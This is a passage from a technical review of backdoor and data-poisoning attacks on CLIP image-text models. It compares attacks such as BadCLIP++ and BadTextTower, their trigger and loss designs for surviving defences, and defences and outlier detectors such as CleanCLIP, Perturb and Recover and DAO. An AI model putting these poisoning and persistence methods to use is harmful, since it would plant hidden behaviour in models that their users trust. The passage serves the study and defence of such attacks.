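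$$\operatorname{mean}_i \lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2 = 1-\lVert \bar v\rVert^2 \approx 1-\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The spread is therefore about 0.90 for ordinary images and 0.22 for triggered ones. Chen and colleagues calculated the same kind of compression for Noisy Alignment, but here it occurs in CLIP. Both results concern only triggered images.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and direct manipulation

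A model trained on 3 million pairs has a zero-shot accuracy of only about 19% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's published CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 59.6%. An attacker can download OpenAI's model, fine-tune it on partly poisoned data and publish the result. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack succeeded on 94.6% of triggered images, and accuracy fell only to 58.4%. The poisoning rate of 0.3% was thirty times Carlini and Terzis's 0.01%, but Bansal and colleagues used about as many poisoned pairs as in their pre-training attack.

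Other attackers act on the encoder more directly. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) describes BadEncoder as altering a trained encoder so that it maps triggered inputs towards the target's representation. Two different attacks are called BadCLIP. One, by Siyuan Liang and colleagues, optimises the trigger pattern against an existing CLIP model, then fine-tunes the model on poisoned pairs. The other, by Bai and colleagues, works only when the image trigger appears with a prompt the attacker has trained. Below, "BadCLIP" means the first attack unless the text names Bai.

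In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) extended BadCLIP with a trigger that resembles a QR code and with loss terms that make the backdoor harder to remove. They compared it with earlier attacks on the version of OpenAI's CLIP that has a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last column of the table shows the results after they froze the image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings of ImageNet photographs.

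| Attack | Clean zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot success rate | Success rate with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.69% | – | – |
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 58.67% | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| BadEncoder | 58.63% | 88.97% | 1.38% |
| BadCLIP | 58.60% | 98.81% | 76.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | 58.92% | 99.99% | 87.43% |

All four attacks seem to have little effect on performance with ordinary images and to be highly effective in the zero-shot test. However, their results differ sharply with the linear classifier, which suggests that they place triggered images in different positions in the embedding space.

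### Triggered images and real photographs of the target

Bansal and colleagues added a trigger to copies of 500 ImageNet photographs. They measured the distance between the embeddings of each photograph and its copy as two minus twice the cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.4 in a clean CLIP model and 1.62 in the poisoned model, where the triggered copies formed a separate cluster.

Ordinary photographs of bananas, the attack's target, lay among the other ordinary images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered images. The appendix that reports this distance does not specify what the triggered images showed, but triggered images of all kinds cluster together, so they all appear to lie far from real bananas.

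Triggered images and photographs of bananas can lie far apart even though the model labels both "banana", because CLIP's loss compares images only with captions. Suppose the banana caption is at (1, 0, 0), a photograph of a banana at (0.5, 0.87, 0), and a triggered image at (0.5, 0, 0.87). Each image has a similarity of 0.5 to the caption, so the model labels both "banana" if all other captions score lower. The similarity between the two images is only 0.25, which corresponds to a squared Euclidean distance of 1.5.

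In MoCo, which compares images with images, Li, Pang and colleagues found the two groups mixed together. Drift grows with overlap in the linear-layer calculation, so if triggered images and real bananas overlap less in CLIP than in MoCo, the attack should displace real bananas less. The lorikeet result might therefore not carry over to CLIP, although the two groups could overlap more in earlier layers than in the final embeddings.

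BadCLIP++ deliberately closes the gap between triggered images and real ones. While choosing the trigger pattern, Liang and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and minimise, among other terms,

$$\operatorname{mean}_i\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max\bigl(\lVert \bar v-\bar v^{*}\rVert^2-\epsilon,\;0\bigr),$$

where $v_i$ are the embeddings of triggered images, $\bar v$ is their average, and $\bar v^{*}$ is the average embedding of real photographs of the target. The first term compresses the triggered images into a tight cluster. The second moves the cluster's centre towards the real bananas until the squared distance is at most $\epsilon$.

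At this stage the attack has changed no weights, so the drift of every trigger-free input is exactly zero. A tight cluster near the target is therefore possible without any displacement of ordinary images. Drift can begin only when the attacker or victim trains the encoder on the poisoned pairs. If the attacker controls that training, Liang and colleagues add a penalty on changes to weights that matter for clean data:

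$$\sum_n F_n\,(\theta_n-\theta_{n,0})^2.$$

Here $\theta_{n,0}$ is the original value of a weight, $\theta_n$ its new value and $F_n$ an estimate of its importance. The penalty plays a similar role to the preservation term in Rickrolling, but it constrains weights rather than embeddings. It may likewise leave the target's neighbours unprotected.

Placing triggered images close to real bananas is meant to make the backdoor last, because fine-tuning that keeps bananas near their captions also tends to keep the triggered images there. Liang and colleagues prove a local version of this argument, showing that the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss do not oppose each other if the distance between the two centres is small enough compared with the distance between target and non-target images. One supporting lemma assumes that the triggered embeddings can move freely, but the attacker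 can adjust only a small patch of pixels, so a complete collapse does not follow.

The linear classifier's results are consistent with this explanation. The classifier learns only from photographs, not from the caption "banana". BadNets ties the trigger to that caption, so the classifier is unlikely to label a triggered image a banana. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ also align the trigger with images of the target, and their success largely carries over to the classifier.

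Other results complicate the explanation. In the model that Bansal and colleagues poisoned during pre-training, a fixed patch still succeeded 89.81% of the time with a linear classifier, compared with 0.19% in the table. Pre-training may embed the association more deeply than brief fine-tuning does, or the part that the two kinds of image share may be enough for some classifiers. Carlini and Terzis had already noticed that a model could be vulnerable in the zero-shot test but not with a linear classifier, but they did not determine why.

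### Which encoder carries the backdoor

Because CLIP's encoders are separate networks, researchers can combine a poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder, or the reverse. Xiang and colleagues did this as part of DIFE, a framework for testing how one poisoned model behaves in different applications. They reproduced five attacks on a CLIP model with a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) and tested them mainly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The table shows how often the model chose the target class for three of the attacks:

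| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.9% | 99.98% | 9.9% | 99.98% |
| BadCLIP | 9.9% | 99.93% | 9.9% | 99.94% |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 9.9% | 99.99% | 9.9% | 100.00% |

With ten classes, a model without a backdoor would score about 10%. The attack's success depends entirely on the image encoder. The attack still works with an untouched text encoder, so the poisoned image encoder must place triggered images near the original position of the target's caption. This agrees with Carlini and Terzis, who expected varied captions to steer the change into the image encoder.

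The swap shows that the usual attacks on CLIP act through a different encoder from the one in Chen and Zhu's diffusion experiments. It does not show that the text encoder was unchanged. The embeddings of captions about the target may have shifted without contributing to the attack, as the embedding of "grayscale photo" did in Rickrolling.

Of the other two attacks, ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions, had almost no effect with any combination of encoders. Bai's BadCLIP succeeded every time when both the trained prompt and the trigger were present, but only about 10% of the time when either was missing.

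Xiang and colleagues then tested the same poisoned models on different tasks. When another system used the image embeddings as features for classification, BadEncoder, BadCLIP, and Carlini and Terzis's attack all succeeded nearly 100% of the time. In the audit's image-text retrieval test, their score fell to 0.0001. In reranking, where CLIP reorders candidates by how well they match a text, none of the three changed how often a target came first.

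These scores are low because the system receives only a text query and searches ordinary images, so a patch on an image has no effect. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) instead used triggered images as the queries and asked CLIP to find matching captions. With a random-noise patch, a target caption appeared in the top five results 99.4% of the time. Retrieval scores can therefore vary widely depending on which side of the search contains the trigger.

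Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower, a backdoor that changes only the text encoder and makes a triggered query for "automobile" behave like a query for "airplane". On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the attack raised the share of searches with a target as the top result by 52.5 percentage points in retrieval and by 89.0 points in reranking. When CLIP chose the best of several generated images, the attack raised the target's share by 75.2 points. In a test that used only the image encoder, the attack succeeded 0.17% of the time.

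Xiang and colleagues present their attack, BadTextTower, as new because it puts the backdoor in the text encoder. None of the five attacks they audited does this, but Rickrolling did it in 2022. Like Rickrolling, BadTextTower combines an attraction term with a preservation term, and it adds a third term that limits how far the trigger shifts unrelated text.

This makes BadTextTower a convenient case for Chen and Zhu's drift metrics. Its main results cover triggered queries and general clean behaviour, so they do not show whether ordinary prompts such as "helicopter" or "jet" drifted. An experiment could measure this and compare those prompts with "truck" and "van". More drift in the aircraft prompts would mean that the damage centres on the target, while more drift in the road-vehicle prompts would mean that it centres on the concept the trigger modifies. The Nightshade experiment could not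 distinguish between these possibilities.

### Removing the backdoor

Defences change a poisoned model or its training, and their successes and failures offer indirect evidence about its structure.

CleanCLIP, the defence by Bansal and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs. It keeps CLIP's usual loss but adds a second one that pulls each image towards an altered copy of itself and each caption towards a reworded copy. The effect of each part on a model with a fixed-patch backdoor was:

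| Loss during fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Usual loss only | 18.49% | 99.8% |
| Added loss only | 13.05% | 0.9% |
| Both | 18.10% | 10.46% |

Clean pairs contain no triggers, so training on them with the usual loss does almost nothing to correct the link between trigger and caption, which survives. The backdoor evidently doesn't interfere much with matching ordinary images to captions, because training on that task would otherwise have weakened it. The added loss trains the encoder to disregard certain changes to an image. After CleanCLIP, the average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a clean model.

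Singh and colleagues suspected that this works only when the trigger resembles the alterations used in training. Those include noise-like distortions, and most earlier triggers consisted of random noise. They replaced the noise with stripes, triangles or the word "Watermarked". The table shows attack success rates for fine-tuned CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Trigger | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover |
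|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Stripes over the whole image | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | not tested | 40.1% | 30.4% |

A further test supports their explanation. When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations, the success rate of stripes over the whole image fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, while the rate for "Watermarked" fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. The defence seems to reduce the encoder's response to particular visual patterns without repairing the embedding space as a whole. The backdoor looks like a strong response to one pattern that can coexist with normal responses to everything else.

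For the striped patch, Singh and colleagues raised the weight of CleanCLIP's added loss as high as 1,000, but the attack's success rate barely changed. Raising the learning rate cut the success rate from 89.1% to 16.8% but also lowered clean accuracy by almost six points. They conclude that when CleanCLIP does remove such a trigger, it works by moving the model's weights far from their poisoned values.

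The learning rate also affects claims that an attack survives a defence. BadCLIP reported a success rate of 89.6% after CleanCLIP, but Singh and colleagues reduced it to 40.1% with different training settings, at nearly the same clean accuracy. BadCLIP++ reports 99.98% for its own attack after CleanCLIP, but its comparison still gives 89.60% for BadCLIP, so stronger settings might also remove more of BadCLIP++. Its abstract reports a success rate above 99.90% under 19 defences, yet its results give 96.32% after CleanerCLIP, a later variant of CleanCLIP that reduced the original BadCLIP to 1.61%.

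RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are defences applied while a model trains on data that may be poisoned. Singh and colleagues describe RoCLIP as periodically replacing an ordinary training step with one that matches altered images to captions from a changing pool. This interrupts the repeated pairing of a triggered image with its false caption. They adapted RoCLIP to fine-tuning, where it removed both backdoors whose triggers cover the whole image, one with noise and the other with stripes, but left most of the patch backdoors in place. It also reduced clean accuracy from about 57% to 47%, compared with about 53% for CleanCLIP.

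SafeCLIP sorts the training pairs into safe and risky groups and trains on each group differently. Singh and colleagues could not adapt it well. On a model with the whole-image stripes, it left an attack success rate of 41% and a clean accuracy of 39%. SafeCLIP was designed for training from scratch, so these results are little evidence of how well it works in that setting. Liang and colleagues report that BadCLIP++ withstands 19 defences, including RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.

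Ranking pairs by how well the image matches the caption can fail to expose poisoned pairs when their captions are accurate. Bansal and colleagues used a clean CLIP model to search for 1,500 poisoned pairs by selecting the worst matches. They found 64.66% of the poisoned pairs with a noise patch, but only three of the 1,500 when the attacker had added the trigger to images of bananas with accurate captions. Huang and colleagues instead look for outliers among the embeddings, which does not depend on mismatched captions.

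In that truthful-caption attack, the trigger appears on actual bananas, so triggered images and the target share visual content throughout training. If overlap causes drift, the embeddings of ordinary banana images should drift more under this attack than under one that puts the trigger on unrelated pictures. The truthful-caption attack had a success rate of 83.58%, high enough for a useful comparison.

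Perturb and Recover deliberately moves the embeddings. Let $f$ be the encoder during cleaning and $f_P$ the poisoned one. For a batch of clean images, Singh and colleagues compute the average squared distance

$$S = \operatorname{mean}_x \lVert f(x)-f_P(x)\rVert^2 = 2-2\operatorname{mean}_x \cos\bigl(f(x), f_P(x)\bigr),$$

and do the same for captions. Training increases both distances until they reach a threshold of 2.15, while CLIP's usual loss restores the match between images and captions. The method does not need to know the trigger.

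$S$ is twice the average Semantic Drift Score. If $S$ stays near the threshold, the average score is about 1.08, and the new embedding of a typical ordinary image is roughly at right angles to its previous one. Yet the noise-patch model's clean accuracy fell only from 57.5% to 53.3%. In Rickrolling, the average score for ordinary captions was about 0.02, more than fifty times lower than 1.08.

Such a large movement can be nearly harmless because rotating all the embeddings together leaves a contrastive loss unchanged. Drift alone therefore does not demonstrate damage, and embeddings can even drift far when a backdoor is removed. Chen and Zhu's claim depends on whether some inputs move differently from the rest, and whether that changes what the model does with them.

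This method's success against noise triggers suggests that the backdoor depends on a more fragile arrangement of weights than the general match between images and captions does. Clean data can restore that match but contains nothing that would restore the backdoor. The striped patch is an exception, and still succeeded 42.4% of the time after cleaning. On a ViT-B/32 model, fine-tuning on 500,000 synthetic pairs reduced that trigger's success rate to 3.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 48.0%. Liang and colleagues did not include Perturb and Recover among the 19 defences they tested, so they do not show whether BadCLIP++ would survive it.

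### Average accuracy and damage near the target

In their main results, all these attack and defence studies measure harm to ordinary images by average accuracy. Carlini and Terzis, for example, report that none of their poisoned models had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy. Such averages can hide severe local damage. If accuracy drops by 30 points on five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and stays the same on the rest, the average falls by

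$$\frac{5\times 30+995\times 0}{1000}=0.15 \text{ points}.$$

An accuracy of 59% on 50,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so a loss of 0.15 points would be smaller than the standard error. Comparing two models on the same images reduces the uncertainty, but the loss would still look negligible in a table. The damage would be obvious within a single class, where a 30-point loss means 15 more errors on ImageNet's 50 test images.

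The published averages are consistent with damage on this scale. BadCLIP++ lowers accuracy by 0.77 points, from 59.69% to 58.92%. That is enough for 25 classes, more than the number of fruit classes in ImageNet, to lose 30 points each. The decline could equally be spread thinly over all classes or be unrelated to the backdoor. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean CLIP model on clean data in their tests of defences, its accuracy fell to 55.38%, so harmless training can lower average accuracy more than the attack does.

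Liang and colleagues also report accuracy on sketches, a newer version of ImageNet and deliberately difficult photographs, but each figure is an average over many classes, so it does not isolate those near the target. A near-target test would report accuracy on bananas and other fruit separately. It would also count how many trigger-free images of lemons the poisoned model classifies as bananas, since attack success rates include only images with the trigger.

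The closest result to such a test is the distance of 1.5 that Bansal and colleagues report, in the poisoned model, between triggered images and trigger-free images of the target, bananas. This measurement does not include the same banana images in a clean model, so it cannot show whether the backdoor moved the banana embeddings. It also leaves out neighbours such as lemons.

Singh and colleagues trained models suitable for this comparison. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with the same striped patch and three different targets, banana, refrigerator and strawberry. Average clean accuracy was 57.6%, 57.5% and 57.6% respectively, so the choice of target had no visible effect on the average. Since the models share a starting point and a training procedure, each can serve as a control for the others. If the embeddings of strawberry photographs drift further, or accuracy on those photographs falls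 more, in the strawberry model than in the refrigerator model, the target is the likely cause. The banana model would then show whether the damage extends to a fruit related to the target.

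## Measurements of poisoned samples in CLIP's embedding space

Most of the attack and defence studies judged poisoned CLIP models by their outputs. Huang and colleagues instead examined where a poisoned model places its own training data in the embedding space, to find and delete the poisoned pairs in a web dataset. They report that poisoned images lie in unusually sparse regions of that space. This geometric signature concerns images that carry the trigger, unlike Chen and Zhu's.

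The CLIP models were trained from scratch on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online, some with a ResNet-50 image encoder and others with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The backdoor's target was usually a banana. The triggers included a small patch, a faint overlay of Hello Kitty (Blend), a periodic pattern (SIG) and a photo filter (Nashville). For most triggers, the poisoning rate was the lowest found that still gave a strong attack, which was 0.01% for the patch on ResNet-50 and 0.1% for most of the others.

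### Scoring isolation

When Huang and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, images with the patch formed a cluster of their own, far from the clean data. A tight cluster ought to look dense. But they score each image within a random batch of 2,048 pairs, and at a poisoning rate of 0.01% a poisoned image has no poisoned companion in its batch with probability

$$0.9999^{2047} \approx 0.81.$$

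Its nearest neighbours are then clean samples a long way off.

The simplest score is the k-distance, the distance from a sample to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The main tests use $k = 16$ and count both images and captions as possible neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares a sample's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)},$$

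where $q$ is the sample and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours. Suppose four clean points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a poisoned one at 10. With $k = 2$, the poisoned point has a k-distance of 8. Its neighbours at 3 and 2 have k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (8/2 + 8/1)/2 = 6. The clean point at 1 scores 0.75.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around that neighbour. If both neighbours had a dimensionality of 2, the poisoned point would score (4² + 8²)/2 = 40. DAO is the same as SLOF when every dimensionality is 1.

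The table shows how well two of these scores separate poisoned from clean samples. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance.

| Attack | k-distance, ResNet-50 | DAO, ResNet-50 | k-distance, ViT | DAO, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.75% | 99.86% | 98.48% | 95.27% |
| Patch on real bananas, truthful captions | 96.75% | 97.06% | 69.22% | 70.82% |
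| Nashville | 99.51% | 99.62% | 99.06% | 96.83% |
| Blend | 99.82% | 99.88% | 99.68% | 84.50% |
| SIG | 99.67% | 99.69% | 99.33% | 96.06% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.50% | 98.76% | 78.28% | 86.81% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 99.96% | 99.96% | 95.71% | 98.16% |

SLOF comes within four points of DAO throughout. On ResNet-50, poisoned samples are isolated under every attack in the table, including one without a trigger. On the transformer, isolation varies more between attacks. The weakest result there is for the attack with truthful captions, which succeeded only 19% of the time, so the encoder may barely have learned it. But WaNet, which subtly warps the image, was easy to detect on the transformer, with a k-distance AUC of 98.45%, even though it succeeded only 12.2% of the time.

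Many ordinary web images are as isolated as the poisoned ones, so even a detector with a high AUC can flag many clean images. These include placeholders that read "this image is no longer available" but have kept their original captions. To catch 95% of the patched images on ResNet-50, DAO must also flag 0.28% of the clean ones. In 2.3 million pairs, that is about 6,400 clean images alongside some 220 poisoned ones. On the transformer, DAO must flag 30% of the clean images.

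An older detector, Cognitive Distillation, allows a more direct comparison between supervised and contrastive training. It looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. In supervised classifiers that part is smaller for poisoned images, but Huang and colleagues found it larger in CLIP and reversed the score. The reversed score reached 97.17% for the patch on ResNet-50 but only 8.40% on the transformer, although both encoders were trained with the same loss. The original score would have worked on the transformer, because the part was smaller for poisoned images there, as in supervised classifiers.

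### Removing the outliers

To test the scores as a defence, Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the ResNet-50 model from scratch. The success rate fell below 1% in seven of the nine attacks. It was 9.6% for Nashville and 15% for the attack with several targets. Clean accuracy changed by no more than about a point. For the patch, removing 1% of the data was enough.

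The researchers also tested whether an attacker who controls the training could make poisoned images less isolated by adding their SLOF to the loss. The detection AUC instead rose from 99.86% to 100%. They attribute this to the number of possible batches, since an image made to look ordinary among one set of neighbours still stands out among others.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the detector against 19 attacks on image-text models and got a very different result. For the patch backdoor, the detector flagged 4.80% of the poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean ones, no better than chance. It found 13.20% of the pairs poisoned by BadCLIP and 6.33% of those poisoned by BadCLIP++. The average over all 19 attacks was 7.41%.

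The two results may not conflict. For the patch and both versions of BadCLIP, Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, less than a twentieth of the original amount. They also assume a defender who filters the data before training a model on it. The original method scores embeddings from a model trained on the poisoned data, because an encoder that has never learned the trigger should not separate triggered images from clean ones. If they ran the detector on a public encoder, chance performance would be expected.

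Li and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that isolation is essential to a backdoor. In a linear layer, the training updates from two poisoned examples reinforce each other in proportion to

$$(h_i\cdot h_j)(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j),$$

where $h$ is an example's input to the layer and $\delta$ the gradient at the output. A successful attack therefore benefits from poisoned examples that resemble one another and push in the same direction. Nothing in the expression requires them to lie far from clean data. BadCLIP++, which places triggered images near real bananas, is built to avoid exactly that distance.

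### Rarity as well as position

The earlier example had clean points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and a poisoned point at 10. With $k = 2$, adding two more poisoned points at 10.5 and 11 reduces the first poisoned point's k-distance from 8 to 1 and its SLOF from 6 to 1.5. With $k = 3$, its third-nearest neighbour is still a clean point, so its k-distance is 7.

Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they put more poisoned samples in a batch. The k-distances of clean samples hardly changed, while those of poisoned samples fell sharply. They then tested the detectors at different poisoning rates, using the patch trigger. The second column, calculated here from the batch size, gives the average number of other poisoned images in a poisoned image's batch.

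| Poisoning rate | Poisoned companions | k-distance | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.29% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 69.82% |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00% | 99.66% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 64.88% | 1.18% |
| 10%, with $k = 256$ | 205 | 100.00% | 99.98% | 0.00% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, DAO with $k = 16$ is not far above chance, because most of a poisoned image's neighbours are also poisoned. Raising $k$ to 256, which is more than the typical number of poisoned neighbours, restores the contrast with the clean data.

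The sparsity at low poisoning rates comes mostly from how few poisoned images there are, but at higher rates something about their arrangement also contributes. At 5%, a poisoned image has about a hundred other poisoned images as potential neighbours, yet its 16th nearest neighbour is still further away than a clean image's. Fewer than 16 of those hundred can therefore be as close to it as a clean image's nearest neighbours are. The poisoned cluster is compact compared with random pairs of images, the comparison Carlini and Terzis made, but loose compared with a clean image and its closest neighbours.

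### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The last column of that table, LID, comes closest to a test of low dimension in CLIP. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random sample lies within distance $r$ of a given point. Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how fast that probability grows:

$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If the data fill a line around the point, doubling the radius doubles $F$ and the LID is 1. On a plane, doubling the radius multiplies $F$ by four and the LID is 2. In practice researchers estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the nearest neighbours. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate is

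$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at nearly equal distances give a high estimate, and a few very close neighbours give a low one.

Huang and colleagues treat a high LID as suspicious, following earlier work on adversarial examples and on backdoors in supervised models. An AUC below 50% therefore means that poisoned samples tend to have a lower LID than clean ones:

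| Attack | LID, ResNet-50 | LID, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.29% | 45.36% |
| Patch on real bananas, truthful captions | 88.23% | 70.28% |
| Nashville | 61.07% | 25.52% |
| Blend | 54.94% | 12.92% |
| SIG | 54.03% | 17.60% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 97.11% | 77.92% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 80.60% | 79.00% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, poisoned samples nearly always have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than clean samples when the trigger is a patch and the encoder is ResNet-50. With the Blend trigger, they have a lower LID in 87% of comparisons on the transformer, and there is almost no difference on ResNet-50. Backdoors therefore don't always make their surroundings low-dimensional.

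The patch results at different poisoning rates are even harder to reconcile with a fixed dimension. The trigger and the type of encoder stay the same, but the AUC falls from 99.29% at 0.01% to 0.29% at 1%. The line example suggests why. With $k = 4$, the poisoned point at 10 has neighbours at distances 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the formula gives an LID of 5.8. Adding a second poisoned point at 10.5 changes the distances to 0.5, 7, 8 and 9 and lowers the estimate to 1.2. All the points lie on a line in both cases, so the first estimate is high only because the neighbours are all far away at similar distances.

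This explanation can be checked against the attack on one chosen image, which repeats that image with different captions. Any other poisoned sample in the batch is therefore an exact copy at distance zero, which forces the LID estimate to its minimum. Without a copy, the image is isolated and its estimate should be high. If the presence of a copy decided every comparison, the AUC would equal the chance of having no copy in the batch, which is 81% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The observed values are 80.60% and 79.00%, with 80.69% on Conceptual 12M and 81.83% on RedCaps, two further datasets. For this attack, the LID score seems to reflect little more than whether the batch contained a copy.

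The attack with three triggers also has a higher LID, which is consistent with its images having fewer companions. If the triggers share the 0.1% poisoning rate equally, a poisoned image has on average only 0.7 companions with its own trigger, compared with 2 for a single trigger at the same rate. The number of companions does not explain why the two encoders differ, since Nashville, Blend and SIG each have the same poisoning rate on both. The transformer may pack images with the same trigger more closely together.

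These results don't refute Chen and Zhu's claim of low-rank drift, because LID describes the positions of points in one encoder, while drift is the difference between two encoders. The points scored here are poisoned training images, and their neighbours are the clean images and captions that happen to be in the same batch. LID and rank can differ even for the same set of points. A curve that winds through fifty perpendicular directions has an LID of 1, but describing it takes all fifty directions, so a rank measure such as EVR@2 could be low. The LID results do rule out the simpler claim that poisoned samples in CLIP always occupy a low-dimensional region, as measured by LID.

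### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images in the unpoisoned Conceptual Captions dataset by DAO score. The top-ranked images included many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The dataset contained 798 of these, about 0.03% of the total and three times the share that suffices for a patch backdoor.

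To find out whether models had learned this as a backdoor, they searched for a trigger. Their method optimises a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that pastes the pattern onto any image $x$:

$$x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x.$$

The aim is to make $x'$ match the cake caption while keeping the mask small and smooth. The recovered trigger succeeded on 92.38% of ImageNet test images with their own CLIP model. A trigger recovered in the same way succeeded on 98.92% with a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP and trained on Conceptual 12M.

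A pattern optimised like this might work for any caption, so they repeated the search for "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts had success rates of 45.37% and 13.09%. The gap between the cake and shark results supports their interpretation, but the cake search began from one of the birthday cake pictures, while the shark searches began from random values. A pasted cake also gives a model a legitimate reason to match a caption about cake, whereas a checkerboard patch is unrelated to bananas. A stricter control would start the shark search from a shark photograph, or repeat the cake search on a model trained without the 798 pairs.

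No attacker planted the cake pictures, but repeating similar images with one caption was enough to place them among the strongest outliers. Isolation therefore seems to indicate a narrow, heavily repeated association, whether or not anybody intended harm. Researchers could use the same data to create the harmless control that Chen and Zhu's experiments lack, by training CLIP with and without the 798 pairs and measuring whether photographs of wedding cakes and muffins move more than photographs of trucks.

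### Spectral signatures

Before the work on CLIP, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) argued that backdoors leave a mark in the representations of supervised image classifiers. According to the paper, training favors amplifying the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label. Poisoned images in the target class should then differ from clean ones along a common direction.

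Their method takes one label at a time, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out. It averages the representations of all examples with that label and finds the direction $v_1$ along which they vary most. Each example then receives a score such as

$$\bigl((h_j-\bar h)\cdot v_1\bigr)^2,$$

where $h_j$ is its representation and $\bar h$ the average. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes $v_1$ as a "dominant outlier direction" that the trigger introduces. The claim resembles "low-rank" in that one direction carries the signal, but that direction separates triggered images from clean ones. It does not describe how clean images have moved.

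The method depends heavily on the share of poisoned examples. If a fraction $p$ of a group is poisoned and the averages of the two parts are a distance $D$ apart, the separation adds

$$p(1-p)D^2$$

to the variance along the line between them. With 5% poison and a distance of 10, in units of the clean standard deviation, the addition is 4.75, compared with a clean variance of 1. The poison then determines the leading direction.

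CLIP's training data have no class labels, so the calculation would have to include the whole dataset. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the separation between poisoned and clean images adds at most 0.0004 to the variance, because two averages of unit vectors are at most 2 apart. The similarities that Carlini and Terzis measured imply a total variance of about 0.90 for ordinary images, or an average of 0.0009 in each of the 1,024 dimensions of the ResNet-50 embeddings. Since this average is larger than 0.0004, the separation alone cannot produce the leading direction, however far away the poisoned cluster lies. A local score such as the k-distance avoids this problem because it compares each image only with its nearest neighbours.

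Huang and colleagues compared only detectors that apply to CLIP, so they left out spectral methods. The closest evidence comes from *ASSET* (2023), which tested spectral methods on SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only images. For these tests, *ASSET* replaced the supervised feature extractor with one trained without labels. SPECTRE is a later refinement of the spectral method.

| Attack on SimCLR | Poison found, spectral | Clean images flagged, spectral | Poison found, SPECTRE | Clean images flagged, SPECTRE |
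|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0.08% | 7.89% | 0.64% | 7.86% |
| Coloured square | 0.44% | 7.87% | 2.36% | 7.77% |
| CTRL (frequency pattern) | 1.20% | 1.50% | 0.40% | 1.51% |

The first two attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, so there may have been little for the methods to find. CTRL is the fairer test because it succeeded 81.4% of the time, and neither method beat random selection on it. Poisoned samples made up 0.5% to 1% of the data here, so extreme rarity is not the only obstacle to detection. In supervised classifiers, the original spectral method found 95.6% of the images poisoned by BadNets and 99.8% of those with a blended trigger. But it found none or almost none for three of the seven supervised attacks, so the signature is not universal there either.

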